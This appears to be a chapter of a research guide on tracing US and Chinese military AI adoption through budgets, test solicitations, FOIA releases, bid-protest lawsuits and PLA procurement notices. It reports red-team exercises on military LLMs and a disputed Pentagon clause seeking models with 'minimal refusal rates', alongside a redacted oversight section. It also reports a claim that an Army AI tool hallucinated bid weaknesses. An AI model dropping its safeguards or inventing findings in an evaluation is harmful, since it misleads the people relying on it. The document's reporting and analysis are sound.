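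Readers can learn little about any one project from an increase in the whole account. For example, the Joint Staff requested $121.8 million for its training programme for 2025 and ended up with $128.2 million, because Congress added $7.0 million and cut $0.6 million. The programme change summary in the next set of budget books lists these changes.

Journalists usually write about the budget request because it comes out first. In the summer of 2026, the Congressional Research Service reported that Congress had passed neither the fiscal 2027 defence authorisation act, which sets policy and recommends sums, nor the appropriations act, which provides the money. An article that cites April's budget books to say the Pentagon "is spending" $58.5 billion on AI in 2027 would therefore be wrong, because the books show only the request.

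The department can also move money after Congress has provided it, a process called reprogramming. It sends Congress a baseline for the year, such as the Department of Defense's *DD 1414 Base for Reprogramming Actions* (2026), and measures later moves against it. In its statement on the 2026 appropriations, the Senate Appropriations Committee treats the lines in the R-1 and P-1 as the units to track and sets a $15 million threshold. The department generally needs the committees' advance approval only for moves above that threshold.

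This matters for small AI projects. Cyber Command's $5 million was well below the threshold and was for one project inside a much larger budget line. The command could probably have spent twice as much on AI, or almost nothing, without a formal request to Congress. A researcher who wants to know what happened to the $5 million needs to check the 2025–26 figures in later budget books, and then the contracts.

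### Combining budgets with award records

Budgets show intentions over several years better than award records do. For example, Cyber Command expects its AI research funding to peak in 2027, which no contract record would reveal. Budgets also tend to name users more clearly. The Joint Staff's budget book lists the crisis team in the National Military Command Center among the users of its software, whereas the description in Cyber Command's award record for OpenAI names no users.

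Offices also have to tell Congress what they expect to achieve. Cyber Command promises "measurable" improvements in intelligence, attack, defence, and shared foundations such as model training. The next budget book should report on them. Cyber Command wants more money, but its claims are specific enough for a congressional committee or a journalist to ask for the measurements.

Budgets are much worse at identifying suppliers and models. The published accounts of Cyber Command's 2027 request name neither, and matching a budget line to a contract is often guesswork. For example, the money for the command's $3.5 million OpenAI agreement probably didn't come from the $5 million requested for the project in 2026, because the command signed the agreement in October 2025, before Congress had passed the 2026 appropriations. Yet the agreement seems to fit the project's aim of training cyber staff,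 and it would have used up most of the requested money.

Budgets also don't show whether anyone uses the tools. The plan to provide LLMs at several classification levels is a good reason to search for new Cyber Command contracts, including orders placed through cloud companies and resellers. If Congress funds the project, records of these contracts should start to appear about three months after the first ones are signed.

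## Reading requests for testing and evaluation

Offices have to sound confident in budget requests to Congress, but asking for help with testing requires them to admit what might go wrong. A test request can therefore describe the task a model would do, the failures the buyer fears, the test data and the level of secrecy. Award records rarely include any of these details.

In August 2026, for example, the Army asked companies for AI agents to defend its networks under Project Griffin. *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won't run up token costs* (Lawrence, 2026) describes agents that would take in data from the Army's network sensors and act against intruders automatically. An Army official worried about "a bunch of agents roaming around" because an adversary could attack them. The Army also wanted to keep token costs down. Griffin is mainly a request to build agents, but it shows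 which failures the Army expects.

### How to read a request

Searching for "evaluation" returns many false hits, because "evaluation criteria" in a solicitation usually means the criteria for choosing the winning bid. Other notices are for AI that helps test weapons, not for testing AI itself. Terms such as "red team" (people who attack a system to find its faults), "benchmark" and "assurance" work better. The CDAO also posts calls on Tradewinds, its own marketplace, so a search of SAM.gov alone can miss them. The Defense Innovation Unit and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, also publish their own calls.

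Search terms have to change for documents from autumn 2026. In September, President Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence" in official correspondence, websites, reports and job titles. Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the CDAO is now the Super Intelligence Office and ai.mil has become SI.mil. A search for "SI" will return false hits because the letters also mark signals intelligence in classified documents.

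In a genuine request, the wording of the task matters most. "Organising the findings of after-action reports" describes a job that military staff already do, whereas "military applications" could mean almost anything. A request to test a system that the office's staff can already log in to is evidence of access, the fourth of the six stages of adoption. A request about models in general is evidence only of stated interest.

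The measure of success comes next, and the number of trials matters as much as the pass mark. If an office requires a model to answer 50 test questions without a serious error, a model that passes could still fail on almost 6% of similar questions, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show a failure rate below 1%, the office would need about 300 questions and no failures. Even a 1% failure rate on a service like GenAI.mil would mean 200,000 bad answers in its first five months, at the low estimate of 20 million prompts.

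The source of the test data can also affect how much to trust a result. A contractor that writes the test questions and also sells a model could train the model on them. A requirement for classified data suggests that the office wants the model for classified work, in which case the results will probably stay classified too. Good results on public data are weak evidence of how a model would handle intercepted messages.

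A researcher should compare the delivery date for test results with the date when users get access to the tool. Results that arrive after launch can still improve the tool, but they cannot inform the decision to launch it.

### Requests and awards since 2024

The table lists the main public requests and awards. Apart from the Scale AI umbrella agreement, no sums turned up for any of them.

| Date | Document | Task | Stated measure or concern |
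|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | One-year contract with Scale AI | Military support work, such as organising after-action findings | Model performance on purpose-made test sets |
| Summer 2024 | CDAO request for information | Foundation models in general | Gaps in current testing |
| September 2024 | CDAO call for ways to test generative AI | Military applications in general | None found |
| Autumn 2024 | Red-team exercise run by Humane Intelligence | Summaries of clinical notes, medical advice chatbot | Number of vulnerabilities and biases |
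| By May 2025 | Research for two Pentagon offices | Tests to inform purchases of LLMs | None found |
| Undated | Scale AI umbrella agreement, up to $100 million | Data preparation and model testing | Reliability, bias and safety |
| August 2026 | Army request, Project Griffin | Cyber defence agents | Speed, token costs, new vulnerabilities |

The CDAO's contract with Scale AI, a company that prepares data for AI developers, is the earliest. DefenseScoop (2024), citing a company statement, reported that Scale would measure model performance, give troops real-time feedback and create test sets for the public sector. Scale AI also announced that it would build the benchmarks into its own testing platform. The arrangement has a weakness because Scale was writing the department's tests in the same year that it started offering the department a model, Defense Llama, which it launched in November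 2024.

The CDAO then asked experts to identify gaps in the testing of foundation models, according to ExecutiveGov's *CDAO issues RFI on generative AI test and evaluation assurance innovations*. Answers were due by 13 July, apparently in 2024, and the office planned to use them to set requirements and investment. Smith (2024) reports in *CDAO Seeking Solutions to Test Gen AI for Defense Use Cases* that by September it was asking for solutions. The order of these documents suggests that the CDAO hired Scale before it had a settled view of what good testing would involve.

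The medical exercise produced the most detailed public results. In the autumn of 2024, more than 200 clinicians and health analysts from the military tried to find faults in three popular LLMs, according to the Defense Health Agency's *2024 Lays the Foundation for Using Artificial Intelligence in Military Medicine* (2025). Nextgov's *DOD announces completion of pilot to identify medical AI vulnerabilities* (2025) names the two uses they tested, summaries of clinical notes and a chatbot for medical advice. The participants reported over 800 potential vulnerabilities and biases, or about four per person. That total can't be read as a failure rate without the number of attempts, and it may count many versions of the same fault. The CDAO's longer-term aim was to turn the findings into benchmark data for testing later tools, according to Fox's *DoD to develop scalable genAI testing datasets*.

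In May 2025, Lanus, Chandrasekaran and colleagues presented *Test and Evaluation of Large Language Models to Support Informed Government Acquisition*, on testing LLMs before the government buys them. The Pentagon's research and engineering office and its independent testing office helped pay for the research. The researchers worked under a framework contract, HQ003424D0023, so the price of the study would be in one of the orders under that contract.

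MSPoweruser's *Scale AI wins $100M DoD ceiling contract* describes an agreement under which the Defense Department can ask Scale for anything from labelled data to red-teaming. This is the largest sum but also the least certain, because the $100 million is only a ceiling on what the department may spend.

### The department's testing guidance

The Pentagon published most of its guidance on testing AI between December 2024 and February 2025. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets procedures for operational testing, which checks whether a system works for its intended users in realistic conditions. The *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers earlier tests, done while engineers are still building the system. Both deal with AI in general.

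The CDAO's guidance specific to generative AI is its *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024), which puts into practice an earlier memo telling military organisations to address the risks of generative AI proactively. The CDAO's testing frameworks give a useful checklist for reading requests. They list functionality, reliability, interoperability, compatibility and security for a model inside a larger system, and effectiveness, suitability and survivability for operational tests. A request that covers only the accuracy of answers leaves out most of these.

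Publishing guidance does not show that anyone follows it, and the office responsible for promoting it has been understaffed. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports GAO's finding that the CDAO's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its 10 posts by February 2026. By April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan for responsible AI were incomplete. The division's working council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials said other priorities had interfered, including writing the guidance on generative AI.

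### Uses with and without a public test

The next table compares the test requests above with uses that officials or journalists have described, some of which are still plans or prototypes.

| Use | Public evidence of use or plans | Public test request |
|---|---|---|
| Office work | GenAI.mil and the Army's Workspace | Scale AI contract covers similar tasks; none found for either service |
| Medical support | Ask Sage tokens for the Defense Health Agency | Red-team exercise |
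| Intelligence summaries | Maven, which combines intelligence from many sources | None found |
| Planning | Thunderforge prototype | None found |
| Cyber operations | Army and Cyber Command plans for agents | Project Griffin, in part |
| Targeting support | Claude, through Maven, in the Iran campaign | None found |

The public requests are mostly for work that the military can describe openly. No public request to test a language model for targeting has turned up, even though Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that US Central Command used Claude through Maven in Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran.

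A missing request has four possible explanations. One is that the department may have tested the system in house, which needs no solicitation. The CDAO has had a division for assessing AI since before the 2025 agreements with the model makers. It is now harder to check whether that division still has the staff, because the SI.mil leadership page lists only two people.

The testing may also be classified, which is the most likely explanation if a model runs on secret networks. A realistic test of Claude in Maven would need secret data and testers with security clearances, and neither the request nor the results would normally be public.

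The vendor may have done the testing. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* urges the Pentagon to run its own tests instead of relying on "vendor-led or ad hoc evaluations." Model makers test their products before release, and those with Pentagon agreements are contractually required to forecast risks. But a general safety test may not cover the military task, and the vendor has an interest in the result.

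The last possibility is that little testing took place. GAO interviewed officials at five agencies, including the Defense Department, and listed early testing and continuous evaluation among the main challenges in buying AI. That makes weak testing plausible, but it does not show that any particular system went untested. The search may also have missed a test that was only one clause in a larger contract. A researcher should therefore report only that they found no public test request.

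### The independent testing office

The office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) could settle some of these questions. Congress created it in 1983 to judge whether new weapons work before the military buys them in quantity, and it reports to both the defence secretary and Congress. On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the office, 20 days after Lanus and colleagues presented research it had helped to fund. He said the office had redundant functions and that the changes would save $300 million a year.

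Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that the civilian workforce fell from 126 positions, 106 of them filled, to 30. It has since recovered a little. The figures by unit in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to 30 posts in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026. (They add up to only 89 for May 2025, so the table may leave out some units.)

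The number of programmes on the office's oversight list fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Some of the removed programmes had been cancelled or merged, and the office decided that others no longer needed oversight. POGO, a watchdog group, reports a fall from 251 to 152, probably because it used lists from different dates.

The loss of expertise may matter more than the loss of posts. Staff told GAO that they now had more programmes to cover, some in kinds of warfare they did not know well. The order also ended support from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that manages the Pentagon's raw test data. Staff had no access to those data for about two months, according to a letter to Hegseth published by Senator Warren's office (2026). In January 2025, before the cuts, Bertuca (2025) reported in *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare* that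 the office had acknowledged in its annual report that it lacked the tools and expertise to evaluate weapons against AI and other emerging technologies.

DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (March 2026) mentions AI mostly in general terms. Its lists of Pentagon-wide and Army programmes include the F-35 and a new army rifle, but not Maven or any other product known for generative AI. The chapter on *Test and Evaluation Resources* calls for more expertise in measuring the risks of AI-enabled systems, but does not mention generative AI or language models. DOT&E also plans to study how recent staff cuts have affected testing across the department.

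Timing explains part of this gap. The report covers the year to September 2025, and GenAI.mil launched that December, so the next report, likely in early 2027, is the first that could cover it. It is doubtful that it will, because the office concentrates on major weapons programmes and the military often buys generative AI as a subscription or a prototype. Coverage of faster buying routes is already thin. As of February 2026, only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on the Pentagon's "middle tier" fast track were on the oversight list, according to Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Maven is more likely to be covered, because the department's leaders have ordered it to become a formal programme with its own funding.

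The reports have also become harder to find. On 30 July 2026, DOT&E removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website, and the department called this a security measure. POGO found the files still on the site on 17 August and posted its own copies. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross pointed out in their letter that the law requires an unclassified version that needs no distribution controls. Anyone using the reports may want to save copies.

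### Care or haste

A test request can mean that an office has thought about how a system might fail and is willing to pay to find out. It can also mean that the office bought the system before understanding it. Comparing the dates of the request and the purchase often helps distinguish the two.

The timing suggests care in adopting AI for office work. Scale's contract began 15 months before the Army opened its Workspace and 22 months before GenAI.mil, so the results could have shaped both, although no public document shows that they did. The medical case is less clear. The Defense Health Agency took part in the red-team exercise in the same autumn that it bought its Ask Sage tokens. If the tokens were meant for clinicians' patient notes, the agency bought them before it learned about the faults. If they were for paperwork, the timing matters little.

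Project Griffin looks more like haste. The Army asked for help with securing agents in August 2026. By 12 October, Army Cyber Command was expanding its use of agents on networks and had "mapped out" a cyber protection team made up of them, according to Lawrence's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026). Harper's *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative* (2026) reported that the Army picked Amazon Web Services and the integrator World Wide Technology to support Griffin later that month. But the team of agents was only planned, and the agents already in use may do simpler jobs than those the Army wants from Griffin.

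A late test is not always a bad sign either, because generative AI services change after launch. Vincent's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026) reports the Pentagon's announcement on 31 August 2026 that ChatGPT and Grok were joining Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil. Any tests of Gemini before the December launch would not cover the new models, so a careful office would have to test again.

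## Obtaining the contract text through records requests and lawsuits

Test requests and award records rarely include the terms of a deal. The terms are in the contract, which the Pentagon seldom publishes. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone ask a federal agency for its records, and sue if the agency refuses or doesn't answer. Journalists have used it to request military AI contracts and have received anything from hundreds of partly readable pages to nothing.

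### From an award record to a request

The contract's identifier is the most useful thing to include in a request because FOIA staff can look it up. A request for everything about ChatGPT leaves them guessing where to search. USAspending omits other transaction agreements (OTAs), so requesters have to get the identifiers for those from SAM.gov or a commercial copy. A request for an order under a framework contract needs both the order number and the contract number.

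The request should then name the documents:

- the signed agreement, with its statement of work (the description of the tasks) and all attachments
- every modification, by number, with its signature page
- the list of deliverables, meaning the things the supplier must hand over
- any justification for skipping competition
- invoices, which show what the office paid for and when

The list of deliverables can also guide further requests. If a contract requires monthly usage reports, for example, the office should have them, and they would contain information that no award record does.

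Even minor changes in an award record can reveal a document worth requesting. HigherGov's entry for OpenAI's 2025 agreement shows an extra year and an extra dollar, which means there is a modification to request.

The request also has to reach the right office. The Pentagon handles requests through 35 offices, according to the Department of War's *Chief Freedom of Information Act Officer Report to the Department of Justice* (2026). Cyber Command, Africa Command and the Defense Information Systems Agency each have their own office. The CDAO does not, so requests for its contracts presumably go to the office that serves the defence secretary and the Joint Staff. Some purchases call for requests to two offices. For example, the Defense Information Systems Agency approved Africa Command's purchase of OpenAI's tools, so both probably have the documents.

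Officials can withhold text under nine exemptions. These five are the likeliest in an AI contract:

| Exemption | What it protects | What it might hide in an AI contract |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Classified information | Units, missions, secret networks |
| 3 | Information that another law keeps secret | Company proposals |
| 4 | Trade secrets and confidential business information | Prices, technical methods |
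| 5 | Internal deliberation and legal advice | Officials' comments on a draft |
| 6 | Personal privacy | Names of staff |

Exemption 3 lets agencies withhold proposals, business plans and technical information that companies submit in confidence for OTAs, because another law protects these records for five years. Before releasing information that may fall under Exemption 4, the agency normally asks the company whether it objects.

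An agency can also refuse to confirm or deny that a record exists. The Pentagon's offices did this about 867 times in fiscal 2025, roughly once for every 80 requests they processed. They mostly cited classification or another secrecy law, and cited business confidentiality only six times. It is hard for an agency to give this response when a request quotes a published award number, because the government has already confirmed that the contract exists.

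An agency has 20 working days by law to respond to a FOIA request, or 30 in unusual circumstances. The Pentagon often takes far longer. It received 77,423 requests in fiscal 2025, 25% more than the year before, while its offices lost or replaced 37% of their FOIA staff. The backlog rose from 21,436 to 30,476, an increase of 42%, though the Department of War reports it as 27%. Clearing the backlog would take about five months at the 2025 rate, even if no new requests arrived.

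If an agency misses the deadline, the requester can sue without appealing first. A judge can then set dates for releasing records and make the agency justify each redaction, but suing can still be slow. The American Civil Liberties Union sued the National Security Agency (NSA) in April 2024 for documents on its use of AI (Bloomberg Law, *ACLU Sues NSA, Defense Department for AI Spy Program Records*, 2024). Fourteen months later, according to Mealey's *Parties* (2025), the parties in two lawsuits over AI at the Defense Department and the NSA, probably including this one, were still negotiating or had only begun to exchange documents.

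### Blacked-out pages and a long wait

In December 2023, the Air Force Research Laboratory paid Ask Sage $109,490. The procurement record described the purchase only as "Ask Sage: Generative AI Acquisition Accelerator". 404 Media requested the documents and, according to its article *Air Force Documents on Gen AI Test Are Just Whole Pages of Redactions*, received page after page that was completely blacked out, although the work was unclassified. The laboratory also would not explain the purpose of the research.

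The title is the best public evidence of what the money was for. "Acquisition" is the military's word for buying equipment and services, so the tool was probably meant to speed up contracting. The Air Force sought something similar in a research topic that closed in June 2024. No public record links the two, so the purchase may not have been an early trial of the same idea.

Agencies normally have to mark the exemption they used for each redaction, so even a blacked-out page can be useful. A page full of Exemption 4 claims suggests a company's secrets rather than military ones. The law also requires agencies to release any part of a record that they can reasonably separate from the protected parts, so redacting whole pages of an unclassified contract is a good ground for appeal.

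The journalist Joseph Cox has had even less success obtaining a Scale AI agreement. He begins the correspondence, published on the records-request site MuckRock as *OSD/JS on Scale AI HQ08452290064* (Cox, 2024), by explaining that the Navy had sent him to the defence secretary's office. That office received his request on 6 December 2024, so an answer was due on 7 January. Staff then gave 2 February as the date for finishing the search, and later estimated that they would complete the request by 23 April 2025. The published exchange ends there, with the request still marked as awaiting a response.

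Cox drafted the request well, quoting the award number and asking for invoices, statements of work and any justification for skipping competition. The number also shows that the deal is an OTA prototype agreement from fiscal 2022, so the Pentagon set it up before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Scale AI was then best known for labelling data. Later modifications may have added generative AI, but the company's name alone doesn't show that.

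### What the 2025 agreements require

The Intercept obtained more by suing, with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. In September 2026, it reported on more than 400 pages of contract documents, many of them heavily redacted. They cover the Pentagon's 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and some later amendments.

The contracts are much more informative than the award records. The companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The intended uses range from logistics and intelligence to automated decision-making and "warfighting".

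Under all four agreements, the companies also give the Pentagon access to their best models and comment on its plans for adopting AI. They brief officials on how well the models perform, how people use them and where the technology is heading. The Pentagon may in turn give the companies test data for military uses, briefings on its missions and the threats it faces, and its future plans for AI.

A supplier that knows what the military plans to do with AI gains an advantage in competing for the next contract, on top of its fee. Sharing test data is riskier, because it could make the military's later tests of the same companies' models less reliable.

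As part of the work, Google agreed to lead several seminars on "responsible AI" and to brief officials on how adversaries use the technology, in both classified and unclassified settings. Engineers and policy experts from all four companies would join the Pentagon in tabletop exercises, which simulate real situations. The Pentagon hoped the exchange would help refine the models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems.

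Sophia Goodfriend, a University of Cambridge research fellow who studies AI and war, told The Intercept that engineers were working "in lockstep" with the department on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. The passages the site quotes show close cooperation but don't mention targeting, though the redacted parts may. Suppliers of complex military equipment also often send staff to work alongside their customers. The advice on strategy is harder to defend, since the companies are advising the Pentagon on how to adopt the kind of product they sell.

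The companies also have to forecast risks and hold "threat ideation exercises", in which they imagine how future models might cause harm. The Pentagon reasons that the companies know what is coming and can help it avoid "strategic surprise". Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, objects that companies have a conflict of interest when they report on their own products. She said their forecasts so far have offered little evidence and have stressed risks that suit them, such as an AI arms race. A company's forecast can give early notice of what its next model will be able to do, but it can't replace an independent test.

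Researchers can now request the forecasts, seminar slides and exercise reports by name to check whether the companies delivered what they promised in the contract.

The government redacted the deliverables added in later versions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality, so readers can tell that the work expanded but not in what direction.

The classified-networks amendment that OpenAI signed on 27 February 2026 contains the clearest sign of planned operational use. OpenAI will place engineers inside the military to help staff set up and use its models, and they may work in "warfighting support settings", including the combatant commands. This shows that the two sides expected the models to reach headquarters that run operations, but not that any engineer has gone there.

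The same amendment has a section headed "System Oversight", and the government blacked out all of it. The section might set out how OpenAI monitors use of its models, how the military supervises them, or who can switch them off. The Intercept found no such section in the documents it received on xAI or Google. This is only weak evidence that those companies have no oversight terms, because the government had not yet released their agreements for classified networks.

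### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

AI companies train their models to refuse some requests. The consumer version of ChatGPT declined when The Intercept asked it for help choosing which targets to hit first with drone strikes. One of the released documents suggested that the Pentagon wanted a model that would refuse much less often.

A version of modification P00003 to OpenAI's agreement lists the testing and refinement of "OpenAI Mission Models" among the deliverables. It defines these as models that are "designed for national security use cases and have minimal refusal rates". The document does not quantify "minimal" or give examples of requests that the models should accept.

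Whether OpenAI agreed to this is disputed. The Intercept had asked only for final, signed contracts, explicitly excluding drafts, and none of the released documents was marked as a draft. A separate document, signed by both sides on 6 February 2026, indicates that OpenAI accepted an expanded P00003 that day. The Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon told The Intercept that the version with the clause was the final one.

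Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the site to disregard that answer because the Pentagon needed time to investigate. Trevor Tiedeman, a Pentagon official, then suggested that the document might be a draft, but said he wasn't sure what it was or why officials had released it. He promised a full account and later stopped replying. Days after the first retraction, the lawyer said that the document was not the final version and that the correct one would follow, but gave no definite date.

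OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said the company had "never agreed to contract language requiring" minimal refusal rates. According to Evans, the Pentagon proposed the wording in an early draft and agreed to remove it after OpenAI rejected it. The Pentagon's spokesperson made a narrower denial, saying that the phrase does not appear in any "active" contract with OpenAI. That would also be true if a signed version had contained the phrase and a later amendment had removed it.

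The later amendment, from 27 February, has the same heading about testing and refining mission models, but the government redacted everything under it. The contract has changed more than once, so it matters which version a claim refers to.

| Version of OpenAI's agreement | Date | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Original prototype agreement | June 2025 | Purposes, information sharing, risk forecasts |
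| P00003 | 6 February 2026 | Signature document and a disputed text |
| Amendment for classified networks | 27 February 2026 | Embedded engineers; oversight and mission-model sections redacted |
| Added surveillance wording | Early March 2026 | Press and company accounts; not yet formally signed when Axios reported it |

The terms of the request, the missing draft mark, the signature from 6 February and the lawyer's first answer all suggest that the document is final, but none of them is conclusive. People negotiating a modification often exchange several drafts under the same number, so a FOIA officer could easily pick up the wrong file. The signature is on a separate document, so it doesn't prove which text OpenAI accepted. The lawyer may simply have repeated what Pentagon staff said.

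The draft explanation is probably right. OpenAI's denial was categorical, and if it were false, the lawsuit could still expose that by forcing the release of the signed text. But both sides have that text and neither has shared it, although releasing one page would settle the matter. No corrected version seems to have become public by early December 2026.

The evidence supports the claim that the Pentagon asked for models with minimal refusal rates, because OpenAI attributes that wording to the department. It doesn't show that OpenAI agreed, or that the models now on classified networks rarely refuse. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War*, its public defence of the February deal, denies that the company supplies models with the "guardrails off". In the same month as the dispute, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported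 early deployments of "military-tuned" models. That tuning could include fewer refusals, but it could equally mean training on military documents and vocabulary.

Khlaaf thinks "minimal refusal" probably means little or no safeguards. It could also describe a military model that answers lawful questions about targets but refuses to help with a biological weapon. The clause is too vague to show which the Pentagon meant.

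Anyone who receives a contract through FOIA can reduce the risk of this kind of mix-up by requesting the signature page and the text as one file, checking the modification's number and date against the award database, and asking the agency to confirm the version in writing before publication. The Intercept got a confirmation and still ended up in a dispute, so it also helps to ask the company, as the site did.

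### Lawsuits over the contracts themselves

Companies that sue over a contract must make their case in written filings, and much of that material becomes public. One example is *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, in which Anthropic challenged its blacklisting by the Pentagon. The company asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the case was still open in November (Krumins and Ligon, 2026). A less famous lawsuit may reveal more about how the military uses AI in its own offices.

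In late July 2026, Trax International asked the US Court of Federal Claims to order the Army to re-evaluate the bids for support services at White Sands Missile Range. The winner, Southwest Range Services, had bid about $450 million. Washington Technology's *Contractor alleges Army inappropriately used AI to make $450M contract award* (2026) reports Trax's claim that the Army used AI that hallucinated several times and made Trax's bid look weaker than it was. GAO, which rules on bid protests, had rejected Trax's complaint in May.

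Trax's best evidence is the Army's concession that the record did not support one of the weaknesses it had found in Trax's bid. Trax calls this a "classic AI hallucination", with made-up references to its proposal that no evaluator checked. But the Army did not admit that AI caused the mistake, and a human evaluator could also have confused two long proposals. Trax also says the records the Army gave GAO don't show whether a person or an AI tool identified the strengths in the winning bid. The winner's price was $29.4 million higher, so Trax argues that removing the weakness could have changed the result. The Army declined to comment.

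So far, the complaint gives only Trax's account. Lawyers quoted in Tully Legal's *In The News* think Trax may struggle to meet the legal test, which requires proving that the decision was "arbitrary and capricious". But if the judge lets the case go ahead, the Army may have to disclose how it used AI. The public may see less than the lawyers, since courts often seal bidding records to protect companies' prices and methods.

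In an earlier case, Salient CRGT, another contractor, claimed that a Defense Department agency had used AI in place of human evaluators. In January 2026, GAO dismissed the claim as abandoned before the case got that far. Burr & Forman's *Should the Government Use AI Tools to Evaluate Contract Proposals?* (2026) suggests that the company lacked the information to support its claim. The law firm advises bidders to ask pointed questions about generative AI in their debriefings, the meetings where an agency explains its decision. A bidder's notes from a debriefing could also be useful to researchers.

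Washington Technology also reports that the Defense Department has said in several recent solicitations that it uses AI to help evaluate bids. *Did AI blow a $450M Army contract decision?* (Robles, 2026) describes the practice as increasingly common. These notices are easy to overlook because someone searching for military AI purchases would skip a request for range maintenance or catering. But they are among the few procurement documents in which an office describes its own use of AI, so they are better evidence of use than Trax's complaint. Searching SAM.gov for "artificial intelligence" near "evaluation of proposals" should find some of them.

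## Tracking the Chinese military through its tenders

Researchers can check US award records against budget books, press notices or contracts made public through lawsuits. For China's People's Liberation Army (PLA), the main evidence is the notices that military units post to attract suppliers, along with patents, academic papers and company claims. The notices can be very explicit, even about cyberattacks and deepfakes. The largest studies of them come from Georgetown's CSET.

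### Why the PLA advertises

China's state-owned arms conglomerates, the PLA's usual suppliers, have a weak record in AI and related fields, so the government encourages the military to buy from civilian firms and universities, a policy called military-civil fusion. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) suggests that the PLA publishes its tenders so openly at least partly to reach these newer suppliers.

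Firms have reasons to bid even on small contracts. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) reports that registered military suppliers can get subsidies, and that good work on a public contract can lead to invitation-only contracts.

The two CSET studies cover six kinds of notice. The last column gives the highest of the six stages of adoption that each kind can provide evidence for.

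| Notice | Chinese term | What it contains | Highest stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of procurement intent | 采购意向公开 | Early warning of a purchase | Stated interest |
| Procurement announcement | 采购公告 | A call for offers | Stated interest |
| Open tender | 公开招标 | A call for competing bids | Stated interest |
| Request for quotations | 询价 | A call for prices | Stated interest |
| Winning-bid announcement | 中标公示 | The winner, up to three bidders and usually the price | Purchase |
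| Sole-source announcement | 单一来源采购公告 | The supplier, chosen without competition | Purchase |

An award for a new algorithm or a prototype is closer to funded research than to a purchase, so the researcher still has to read the title.

It is unclear how many notices the PLA publishes. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025), a study for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, puts the number on the PLA's procurement platform at around 25,000 a day. In *Artificial Intelligence and the People's Liberation Army* (2025), the data company Datenna advertises a database of over 850,000 records since 2020, which would be about 34 days' worth at that rate. The daily figure may include every amendment and every order for food or building work, or one of the numbers may be wrong.

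### Who wins the AI contracts

CSET's work on these records goes back to October 2021, when Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy published *How the Chinese Military is Adopting Artificial Intelligence*, a study of about 350 contracts. McFaul and colleagues studied 2,857 AI-related award notices from January 2023 to December 2024, about eight times as many.

The researchers first searched award notices for a long list of Chinese AI terms, then sorted the matches in two ways. Keyword lists marked each title as AI-related or not, and GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, classified each notice using a written definition. The researchers accepted the result when the two methods agreed, and a person resolved disagreements.

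The definition is broad, covering anything that "may involve" AI-enabled systems, hardware that could support them, and the collection, processing or labelling of data. The keyword list for titles is just as broad and includes the Chinese words for "software", "server", "data" and "drone". An ordinary server contract could pass both tests and receive no further review. McFaul and colleagues checked a subset of the model's work by hand and call it accurate, but their appendix gives no accuracy figure and no estimate of how many notices the search missed.

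The 2,857 notices name 1,560 winning organisations. The researchers looked closely at the 338 that won at least twice, after crediting subsidiaries' contracts to their parent companies. The number of contracts given below for state-owned companies is calculated from the published averages.

| Winners with two or more contracts | Contracts | Value, where published | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | About 410 | $242.9 million | $747,000 |
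| Firms that report no state ownership | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,000 |
| Universities and research institutes | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,000 |

The Chinese Academy of Sciences won the most contracts, with 92, followed by the state electronics group CETC, with 90. But nearly three-quarters of the 338 winners were firms that report no state ownership, which CSET calls "nontraditional vendors". Two-thirds of those firms were founded after 2010.

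The "nontraditional" label depends on how a firm describes itself, so it needs some care. The drone maker Sichuan Tengden counts as nontraditional, although its founder had been deputy director of a state aircraft design institute and two regional governments had invested in it. The researchers acknowledge that many nontraditional firms almost certainly have informal ties to the state.

Another 1,222 organisations won only once and account for about 43% of the notices. The researchers did not classify them, so the private share of all awards is unknown. It may well be higher than the table suggests, since small firms are more likely to win only once.

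McFaul and colleagues conclude that the PLA "significantly expanded" its AI buying over 2023 and 2024. They compare only May to December of each year because some notices from January to April 2023 are missing. Between those periods, the number of awards rose from 1,039 to 1,249, an increase of 20% (they report 16%), and their value rose by 12.5%. These increases fit their conclusion, but could also have occurred because the PLA began to advertise more of its contracts or use more AI vocabulary in them.

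### What the 9,000 requests are for

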